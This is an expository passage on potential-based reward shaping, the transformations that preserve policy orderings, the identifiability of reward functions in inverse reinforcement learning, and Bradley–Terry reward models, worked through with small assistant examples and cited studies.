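Because the agent does not choose where it starts, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which ones are best. As Klassen points out, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a bonus F does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. We can see why in the case where F depends only on the two states. Suppose an agent in state A can go straight to an end state E or go there through B. Define Φ(s) as −F(s, E). If the bonuses along the two routes always had the same discounted sum, we would have

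F(A, B) + γF(B, E) = F(A, E),

which rearranges to F(A, B) = γΦ(B) − Φ(A), and F would be potential shaping after all. So if F is anything else, one of the two routes carries a larger bonus for some A and B. Now choose an original reward that favours the other route by half the difference, and the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews several attempts to loosen the formula. Devlin and Kudenko let the potential depend on time as well as on the state. All the terms still cancel except −Φ(s₀, 0). If the potential also depends on the action, the remaining term is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which can vary with the first action, so the agent's choice can change unless we add the potential back to the learned values before it acts. Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to convert any bonus into a potential over states, actions and times, but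 Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy, and proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training instead.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasises that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas in many current systems the extra rewards change as the agent's estimates improve or human feedback shifts. If Φ(s) rises after the agent enters s and before it leaves, the shaping reward adds the old value on entry and subtracts the new one on exit, so the terms no longer cancel. The time-dependent formula avoids this by adding on arrival the potential that will apply at the next step.

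### Constants and end states

When episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping. If Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, each step gains γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c, and every return rises by c/(1 − γ). In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) use this to subtract the largest reward from every reward, so they can assume that no reward is positive.

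The argument fails if the agent can end the episode, because the agent then collects the constant more times in a longer episode. Suppose an assistant with a discount of 0.9 can either answer the user, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or ask a further question, which earns 0 and leaves the assistant in the same state. Answering at once is best, since every question delays the reward. In the third column of the table, the reward for every step is increased by 1.

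| Behaviour | Original return | Return with 1 added to every step | Return with potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Ask one question, then answer | 0.9 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| Ask questions forever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With 1 added to the reward at each step, the assistant never answers. Any constant c above 1/9 has the same effect, because answering at once earns 1 + c and asking forever earns 10c.

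An end state must have a potential of 0, because the agent receives nothing after reaching it. So we cannot set Φ to −10 everywhere, as the formula for a constant requires. If we set it to −10 before the answer and 0 afterwards, each question earns 0 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as before, but the answer earns 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. The extra 10 makes up for the later bonuses that the assistant gives up by finishing. Every return is now 10 higher than the original, as the last column shows, and answering at once is best again.

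The same problem arises when training software cuts episodes off after a set number of steps. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then depends on the agent's final state, so the agent gains by being in a state of high potential when time runs out. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a remedy by Grześ that treats the potential of the last state as 0. The paper's own method keeps these potentials to speed up learning, even though this may change the optimal policy.

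### Changes that are safe in a known environment

The converse theorem applies to bonuses that must leave behaviour unchanged in every environment. If we know how likely each action is to lead to each next state, we can change the reward in other ways that also leave behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) defines two of them.

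The first is successor redistribution, which changes rewards across the possible next states while keeping their expected value the same for each state and action. Suppose a search finds a reliable source three times in four, and the original reward for searching is 0 whether or not it succeeds. We could change the reward to 1 when the search succeeds and −3 when it fails, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Every policy keeps the same expected return, but individual returns change, so a risk-averse agent might now avoid searching. Redistribution also lets us assign any reward to a transition that cannot happen. Whether a redistribution preserves expected returns depends on the environment's probabilities. If the search succeeded only half the time, the new rewards would average −1 per search. If rewards can depend only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change them.

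The other, an optimality-preserving transformation, keeps the same actions optimal in every state and may change everything else. R₂ comes from R₁ in this way if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Here E is the expected value over the next state S′. The function Ψ turns out to be the new optimal value function, meaning the expected return from each state onwards under the best policy. We can therefore choose any values we like for the states (with 0 for end states), set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they reach those values exactly, and set all the other rewards anywhere low enough to fall short.

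We can try this on the earlier assistant, which had a discount of 0.5 and could answer at once or look the matter up first. Suppose it can also decline the question, which earns 0 and ends the episode. Looking the matter up is still optimal. We now choose new values of 10 for "asked" and 4 for "informed". Answering after looking the matter up must then earn 4, and looking it up must earn 8, since 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. Declining and answering at once can each earn anything below 10, such as 9 for declining and −5 for answering at once.

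| Reward function | Decline | Answer at once | Look up | Answer once informed | Returns from declining, answering at once and looking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 1.5 |
| Doubled | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Shaped, with Φ = 2 for "asked" and 4 for "informed" | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2, −1, −0.5 |
| Optimality-preserving | 9 | −5 | 8 | 4 | 9, −5, 10 |

Looking things up is optimal in all four rows. In each of the first three, always answering at once is exactly as good as a policy that looks things up two-thirds of the time and otherwise declines. In the last row, declining is far better than answering at once. If training went slightly wrong and the assistant never learned to look things up, it would answer at once under any of the first three reward functions and decline under the fourth.

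The shaped rewards are equivalent to the original ones only for an agent with the same discount we used to build them. An agent with a discount of 0.9 prefers looking up to answering at once by 1.7 under the original rewards, but by only 0.1 under the shaped ones. If the potential of "informed" had been 8 instead of 4, the shaped rewards would have made this agent prefer answering at once.

### What each change preserves

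Skalse and colleagues determined exactly which changes to a reward function preserve each of many things that can be computed from it. They left open which changes preserve the ordering of all policies by expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later settled that case. In this literature, a *trajectory* is one complete course of events.

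| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The return of every possible trajectory from a start state | Shaping with Φ = 0 at all start states |
| Preferences over gambles on those trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at all start states; positive scaling |
| Q-function | Successor redistribution |
| Noisy-rational policy | Successor redistribution; shaping |
| Ordering of all policies | Successor redistribution; shaping; positive scaling |
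| Set of optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations |

Each row gives the whole uniqueness class, which includes any combination of the listed changes. For the two rows about trajectories, we may also change the reward of any transition the agent can never reach.

The *Q-function* of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γQ(S′, A′)], where A′ is the policy's next action. Rearranging gives

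E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(S′, A′)].

The Q-function and the expected reward of each action in each state determine each other. Successor redistribution is defined as the set of changes that preserve these expected rewards, so it also preserves the Q-function. Shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), which changes the Q-function but not the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state.

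Only those gaps matter to a *noisy-rational* agent, which usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. In the Boltzmann-rational version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's *advantage*, its Q-value minus that of the best action, and β is a positive number that controls how consistently the agent chooses well. The assistant's advantages for declining, answering at once and looking up the answer are −1.5, −0.5 and 0. With β = 1, it chooses them 12%, 33% and 55% of the time. Shaping doesn't change these percentages, but doubling the rewards doubles the advantages and changes them to 4%, 26% and 71%. The values of the actions in each state therefore lie on a difference scale.

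No other changes to the reward leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, because we can calculate the advantages from the action probabilities. If we divide an action's probability by that of the best action, the logarithm of the result is βA. Here, ln(33/55) is about −0.5, which is the advantage of answering at once. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They call this agent's policy the maximal causal entropy policy.

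The rows for gambles and for policies differ in how they treat start states. If there are several, comparing gambles can mean comparing trajectories from different start states, so shaping must change the returns from all of them by the same amount. A policy doesn't affect the start state, so the potential can differ between start states.

### Ordering the objects by what they leave undetermined

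We can rank the objects in the table by how precisely they determine the reward function. One object determines it at least as precisely as another if any two reward functions that give the same first object also give the same second object. This always holds when we can compute the second object from the first. For example, we can compute the noisy-rational policy from the optimal Q-function, so every change that preserves that Q-function also preserves the policy.

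If the agent can reach every state, the last four rows of the table form a chain. The Q-function leaves the least about the reward function undetermined, followed by the noisy-rational policy, the ordering of all policies, and the set of optimal policies. Returns and preferences over gambles form a second chain that joins the first at the ordering of policies, because each policy amounts to a gamble over trajectories.

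Returns and the Q-function, however, are not comparable. Giving a reward of 1 for a successful search and −3 for a failed one preserves the Q-function but changes the returns. Shaping the assistant's rewards with a potential of 4 for "informed" and 0 for "asked" does the reverse. Looking up now has a reward of 2 and the informed answer has a reward of −1, so the return is still 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but the Q-value of the informed answer has dropped from 3 to −1. Because each object contains information that the other lacks, knowing both would narrow down the reward further than knowing either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two objects that are not comparable.

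To judge whether two reward functions express the same values, we usually have to choose between the last two rows. Having the same optimal policies is enough if training is sure to find one. Reinforcement learning often doesn't guarantee this, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. That seems the better default, because the second-best options can behave very differently even in a case as small as the assistant's.

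### Why an affine change of returns is shaping plus scaling

Preferences over gambles on trajectories are von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences with the return as the utility, so they determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, G′ = aG + b. The table describes the same class in terms of the reward, as positive scaling and shaping. The proof connects the two descriptions by converting a statement about the total return into one about the reward at each step.

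Suppose G′ = aG + b for every trajectory from a start state. Take a trajectory that reaches state s after n steps. Let g be the discounted reward up to that point and H the return from s onwards, so that G = g + γⁿH, and similarly G′ = g′ + γⁿH′. Substituting these into the affine relation gives

H′ − aH = (b + ag − g′)/γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not depend on what happens after s, and the left-hand side does not depend on what happened before. Both must therefore equal some number D(s) that depends only on the state. Now split the return from s into the reward r for one step and the return from the next state s′, so that r = H(s) − γH(s′). The new reward for that step is

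r′ = H′(s) − γH′(s′) = a·r + D(s) − γD(s′),

which is scaling by a followed by shaping with Φ = −D. At a start state n is 0 and no reward has come yet, so D = b, and Φ is the same at every start state, as the table requires.

A similar argument explains Skalse and Abate's class. Policies can be mixed much as gambles can, because for any two policies there is a third whose expected discounted visits to each state and action are a given weighted average of theirs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern uniqueness proof therefore applies, so if two reward functions order all policies the same way, their expected returns satisfy J′ = aJ + b. Let h be the expected reward of each action under the new function, minus a times its expected reward under the old function. Every policy has the same expected return, b, under h, so in any state that the agent can reach, no action is better than another. If D(s) is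 the expected return under h from s onwards, then h(s, a) + γE[D(S′)] = D(s) for every action, so h is again shaping with Φ = −D. Any remaining difference between the two reward functions leaves the expected rewards unchanged, so it is successor redistribution.

A utility function on an interval scale has two arbitrary numbers, its zero and its unit. A reward function has an arbitrary unit and a separate arbitrary number, called a potential, for every state that does not end the episode. The assistant has four rewards and two such states, so setting aside the unit and the two potentials leaves one number. We can take this to be the two-thirds chance of looking things up that makes up for declining the rest of the time. That number, and the fact that looking up is better than declining, determine how the assistant ranks every policy.

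### Equivalent rewards are not equally easy to learn from

These theorems describe which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Shaping is useful in practice because some equivalent rewards are easier to learn from than others. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which estimates the total reward for the rest of the journey. They also tried half that potential, and a second task in which the agent had to collect flags in order. Good potentials substantially reduced learning time.

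Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained why this works for agents that learn by gradually correcting their estimates of Q-values. Let one agent receive shaped rewards and start with estimates Q′ of 0, while another receives the original rewards and starts with estimates Q(s, a) = Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, the second agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

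r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

Substituting Q = Q′ + Φ turns this into

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a),

which is exactly the first agent's correction. The two sets of estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), and both agents see the same gaps between actions. For such agents, shaping is equivalent to a better or worse first guess. It also gives another reason for setting the potential of end states to 0: as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the Q-values there must be 0.

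The best first guess is the optimal value function. As the assistant's potential, it sets Φ to 1.5 for "asked" and 3 for "informed". The rewards become −1.5 for declining, −0.5 for answering at once, 0 for looking up and 0 for answering once informed. An assistant that considered only its next reward would now correctly choose to look up the answer, whereas under the original rewards it would have answered at once, for a reward of 1 instead of 0.

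*Reward balancing* is a family of methods that look for these convenient numbers directly. Most reinforcement learning algorithms keep the reward fixed and improve the policy. Mustafin and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, instead keep the policy of always taking the largest immediate reward and change the reward until that policy is optimal. Every change is a form of shaping, so the advantages of all actions stay the same throughout. (These methods give each action its expected reward, so the question of redistribution does not arise.)

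In each round, we use the largest reward in each of the assistant's states as that state's potential. In the first round, the potentials are 1 for "asked" and 3 for "informed". Looking up then earns 0 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, answering at once earns 0, declining earns −1 and the informed answer earns 0. The largest rewards are now 0.5 for "asked" and 0 for "informed". After a second round, declining earns −1.5, answering at once earns −0.5, and looking up and the informed answer both earn 0, the same numbers as before.

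Baroncini and colleagues prove that this end point is unique. Among all the shaped versions of a reward function, exactly one has a largest reward of 0 in every state, and for that one the immediately best action is always optimal. In their simplest example, with one state and two actions, rewards of 1 and 2 become −1 and 0. This version serves as a canonical form. Any reward function can then be split into the canonical reward, which contains everything that matters to the ordering of policies (apart from its unit), and the optimal value function, which gives the potential separating the canonical reward from the original. Finding the canonical form is as hard as solving the original problem, since it requires the optimal value function. Baroncini and colleagues report better policies than the earlier balancing method in simulations where the agent has to estimate the environment from samples.

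Equivalent rewards can also hinder training. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train against an adversary. The designer is unsure of the true reward and specifies a set of plausible ones. The adversary searches this set for the reward that is worst for the agent, and the agent learns to do as well as it can against that choice. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and their rewards can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects which action the agent chooses, so the adversary achieves nothing by raising or lowering both by the same amount.

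With perfect information the adversary would never move in such a direction. In practice it works from noisy estimates, and in a small grid world Liu and colleagues found that a persistent and significant part of its updates was pure shaping. They then replaced each reward with one canonical member of its class, which leaves the best achievable worst-case return unchanged as long as the potential at the start is 0. With this change, the agent reached a substantially higher worst-case return. On each of eight larger tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, a version of the method that needs less computation beat the corresponding standard method, by 9% to 108%.

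In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of shaping by training a simulated walking robot with disturbed rewards. The robot scored −188 on the true reward when it learned from the canonical version. When they put back a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the shaping they had removed, the scores fell to −197, −207, −252 and −260. All five reward functions rank policies in the same order, and the amount of training was the same. The choice of canonical form seems to have mattered less, because a simpler one scored −199, within the margin of error.

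Removing shaping helped here, while adding it helped on the grid. These results are consistent because every member of a class is a shaped version of every other, so no reward function is free of shaping in any absolute sense. Liu and colleagues chose the member that was smallest by the same measure that limited their adversary, while Ng and colleagues moved towards the member that made the best action obvious at each step.

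## Can behaviour show which reward function an agent has?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers use it to study animals and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, we can't distinguish them by observing the agent. Skalse and Abate note that this ambiguity is harmless if the agent is noisy-rational and we use the inferred reward function in the same environment, because every reward function that fits the behaviour then ranks all policies correctly. If the agent is optimal, its behaviour shows which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare.

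However, most people who infer a reward function want to use it somewhere new. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change how they make decisions when economic policy changes, so their past behaviour is a poor guide. To predict what they will do next, we need to know their rewards. These are difficult to infer because reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can disagree in another, and because we can infer rewards from actions only if we already know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

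### Moving to a new environment

Suppose an assistant can be in two states, "asked" and "informed". In "asked", it can wait or search. Waiting earns 0, and searching earns 1 whether or not the search succeeds. Three searches in four succeed and move the assistant to "informed", where it stays and earns nothing more. The rest leave it in "asked". The table gives the true reward for searching and three alternatives, with the expected reward per search at three success rates.

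| Reward function | If the search succeeds | If it fails | Expected at 75% | Expected at 74% | Expected at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −5 | 1 | 0.92 | −1 |
| C | −3 | 13 | 1 | 1.16 | 5 |
| D | 51 | −149 | 1 | −1 | −49 |

If we watch the assistant while 75% of searches succeed, all four reward functions explain its behaviour equally well, because each is a successor redistribution of the others. But if the success rate falls to 50%, an agent trained on B would stop searching, although searching is still worth 1.

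The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this can happen in any environment. Given any true reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, we can choose any number as the target expected reward for each action in each state. Some redistribution of the true reward in the first environment then meets all of these targets in the second, for every action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. This works because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so fixing the average reward under one leaves us free to choose the average under the other.

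The environments need not differ by much. D makes searching worse than waiting after a drop of only one percentage point, but this requires much larger rewards. If we knew that every reward was between -10 and 10, the value of a search at 74% would be between 0.85 and 1.12 under every candidate that fits the behaviour at 75%. Such a limit makes the theorem less alarming for small changes, but we can't infer the limit from the behaviour.

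Redistribution requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and the action, two reward functions that give an action the same average reward at 75% also do so at 50%. Some ambiguity remains because of shaping. Writing shaping as a reward for states and actions requires averaging the potential over the next states, and an average that uses the first environment's probabilities is wrong in the second. But shaping leaves only one free number per state, whereas redistribution leaves at least one for every action with an uncertain result.

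*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that potential shaping in its usual form avoids the problem, because its terms cancel along every sequence of events, however likely. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this to replace a learned reward with a shaped version that is easier to read, without changing what the reward favours in other environments.

As with the assistant's shaped rewards, this works only if the discount stays the same. If we shape with γ but the agent uses γ′, its return changes by

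−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …].

The agent now gets a bonus or penalty for every state it visits after the first. Because Φ can be as large as we like, even a tiny change of discount can reverse the agent's choices. Skalse and Abate prove that, because of this ambiguity, a reward function inferred from behaviour under one discount can't be reliably transferred to any other, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

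### Watching the agent in several environments

We can rule out many candidate reward functions by watching the same agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that further experiments could remove from the ambiguity that would remain even if we had seen the agent in every possible environment. When rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, so these rewards lie on an interval scale. Shaping with a non-constant potential is excluded because it would make the reward depend on two states at once.

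Amin and Singh's procedure for measuring the scale closely resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by pairing states and letting the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates. In every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that sends the agent permanently to the best or the worst state. She adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because one experiment can test all the states at once, about 20 experiments can measure 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal, so they set that case aside.

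Few experimenters can move an agent around so freely. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong about some square's reward by more than 5. They prove that always choosing the next maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

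An agent reveals more about its rewards if it sometimes chooses worse actions. Cao and colleagues study an agent that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and whose rewards depend on the state and the action. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states, and any choice of them fits the behaviour. They prove that observing the agent in a second environment with the same rewards usually supplies the missing numbers, if the discount factor or transition probabilities differ enough from those in the first.

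We can see why in a case with two states, A and B, where the agent can move to either state from either. Suppose a wrong reward function fits its behaviour under two discounts, γ and γ′. The error must then be shaping under both, with potentials Φ and Φ′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = γ′Φ′(s′) − Φ′(s) for every s and s′.

Changing s from A to B while keeping s′ the same gives Φ(A) − Φ(B) = Φ′(A) − Φ′(B). Changing s′ instead gives γ[Φ(A) − Φ(B)] = γ′[Φ′(A) − Φ′(B)]. Since γ and γ′ differ, both equations can hold only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so the error is the same constant for every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states more generally that identification fails if shaping in one environment can produce the same reward function as shaping in the other.

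Cao and colleagues therefore obtain a difference scale, whereas Amin and Singh obtained an interval scale. The unit is fixed because Cao and colleagues assume we know how much weight the agent gives to unpredictability. The reward is still known only up to an added constant, which is harmless because their episodes never end. In practice the two environments need to be quite different, because with discounts of 0.9 and 0.89 the two equations magnify any error in our estimates of the agent's behaviour about a hundredfold.

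Observing an agent that faces a deadline can substitute for observing it in a second environment. As time runs out, the agent plans over fewer steps, and the changes in its behaviour let us distinguish immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant if we know the reward for the final state and the agent's actions vary enough in the states where it spends its time. The method fails if the agent must pass through groups of states in a fixed cycle, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the next does not change its behaviour.

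These results do not contradict the transfer theorem, because none of them allows rewards to depend on the next state. If rewards can depend on it, we can learn only one average reward for each action from each environment. We then need at least ten environments to separate the ten rewards of an action that can lead to ten different states.

If we can't collect more evidence, we can still choose carefully among the rewards that remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function that fits. Suppose we must decide in advance how a new assistant will act on one occasion when searches succeed half the time. We know how the old assistant behaved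 when they succeeded 75% of the time, and that every reward is between −10 and 10. A search could be worth anything from −2.67 to 4. Always searching risks losing 2.67 and always waiting risks missing out on 4, but searching with a probability of 60% limits the possible loss to 1.6 on average.

Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given purpose. If the loss is too large, no choice is safe and we need more evidence. Measuring the loss is better than asking only whether all the remaining candidates are equivalent, because slight differences between them may do no harm. Their algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

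### Is the agent maximising or minimising?

So far we have assumed that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. We can apply this to the assistant from earlier sections, which looks the matter up before answering.

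| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| The original rewards | Maximise the return |
| The original rewards with their signs reversed | Minimise the return |
| 1 for whatever the assistant in fact does, 0 for anything else | Take the largest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Always look things up and then answer |

All four pairs produce the same behaviour. Any reward function fits that behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the same behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, since a planner can specify what the agent does in those environments too.

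The noisy-rational model hides this problem. For a single decision, it makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βR), so reversing the signs of both β and R leaves every probability the same. When we said that β is positive, we assumed that the agent tends to choose what it values, and we cannot test that assumption by observing its behaviour.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits gives the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than one for the simplest pair. A few more lines of code then produce either of the last two pairs in the table, so these pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both signs in the sensible pair also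 takes very little code, so simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward function.

The argument requires a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the last two, mainly because it would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person would have to include both facts. The problem of the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture.

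One reply is to measure simplicity differently. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help, because each of the last two pairs has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex rules out those pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and the other in the rest can still meet the requirement. Another reply is to treat biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely hard to carry out and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

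Armstrong and Mindermann favour adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as nearly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step from the reward function, but found significant practical difficulties.

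I think a fairly weak assumption is enough to settle the sign.

If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, then they are not minimising their rewards. But this assumption still allows the third pair in the table, in which a person wants whatever she does.

### Wrong models of behaviour

Any assumption we add about the planner will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the standard models are harmless. If we assume that an agent is noisy-rational, we still find the right optimal policies as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, we can be wrong only about β, because that error only rescales the reward. If we instead assume that the agent is optimal, that assumption must be exactly right.

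Under any of these models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount can infer the wrong rewards. The assistant with a discount of 0.5 can decline a question, answer at once, or look the matter up first. Suppose an observer assumes its discount is 0.9. From how often it takes each action, she correctly infers that answering at once is worth 0.5 less than looking things up, and that declining is worth 1.5 less. She also guesses correctly that looking things up earns 0 and the informed answer that follows earns 3. She then values looking things up at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so she infers rewards of 2.2 for answering at once and 1.2 for declining. The true rewards are 1 and 0. With her rewards and its real discount, the assistant would get 1.5 from looking things up and 2.2 from answering at once, so it would wrongly answer at once.

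A much smaller error can have the same effect. The assistant has no alternative once it is informed, so its behaviour does not reveal the reward for the informed answer. If the observer guesses that this reward is 60 instead of 3 and assumes a discount of 0.51, she infers a reward of 0.51 × 60 − 0.5 = 30.1 for answering at once. At the real discount, looking things up is worth only 30.

Skalse and Abate prove that errors in the transition probabilities can be just as harmful, however small they are. These are worst cases, and as with the transfer theorem, limiting the size of the rewards would rule out many of them. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Still, it is easy to get the discount wrong, because many psychologists think that people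 do not have a constant discount, and researchers often choose one for their software somewhat arbitrarily.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) examines whether we could also learn the transition probabilities from behaviour if we saw the optimal actions for every possible reward function. The actions almost always determine these probabilities if rewards can depend on the next state, but not if rewards depend only on the current state and action. In the second case, with two states and two actions in each, four numbers describe the transitions, and the optimal actions typically leave two of them free. This approach requires us to set the rewards ourselves, so it can't help us find an agent's unknown rewards.

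### Values as a summary or as a cause

How much this matters depends on what we mean by an agent's values. We might mean a summary of how it behaves across environments, as Amin and Singh do. They regard two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour everywhere as the same incentives in different units. The uniqueness class then contains every change to the reward that never affects behaviour in any environment. For rewards on states, these changes are the positive affine transformations. For rewards that also depend on the next state, Skalse and Abate show that preferences over all gambles on courses of events determine the reward up to shaping and positive scaling, provided the discount stays the same. Policies determine it slightly less precisely, even across all environments, because no policy can produce some of those gambles.

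On this view the sign is also a convention, and we can agree to describe every agent as a maximiser. But if we make the reward function fit everything the agent does, we can no longer say that it makes mistakes. We would have to say that someone who offers more for chocolate after thinking of a large number values chocolate more at that moment.

We might instead use "reward function" to mean something inside the agent that causes its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob plays as though his are stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and judge her chances of winning by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge her chances by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could inspect her decision procedure, we could see whether it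 uses the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is high or low. We would also need to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is much harder to work out in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

If values are internal causes, a reward function must represent relations among the parts of a mechanism as well as the resulting choices. The uniqueness class can then be smaller than behaviour alone would allow, because reward functions that differ in sign or by shaping may correspond to different mechanisms. If Alice calls out of habit and nothing in her functions as a reward, the class is empty, although infinitely many reward functions fit her behaviour.

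## What do pairwise comparisons determine about a reward model?

To fit a reward model, developers usually show people, or another AI system, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The most common way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which we described earlier in terms of strengths. If the scores r(a) and r(b) are the logarithms of the strengths of responses a and b, the probability that someone chooses a is

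P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)]).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Taking the logarithm of the odds reverses the formula:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = r(a) − r(b).

The probabilities therefore determine every difference between scores but no individual score, which makes r a difference scale. To get definite numbers, statisticians add a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common ones: making the scores sum to zero or giving one chosen item a score of 0.

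The model can also be wrong. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but all 45 preference probabilities must follow from only nine independent score differences. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce those probabilities.

### A separate constant for every prompt

We can work out the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons links them. Responses linked this way form a group, and we can add a constant to all the scores in any group without changing how well they fit the comparisons. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has at least one group of its own.

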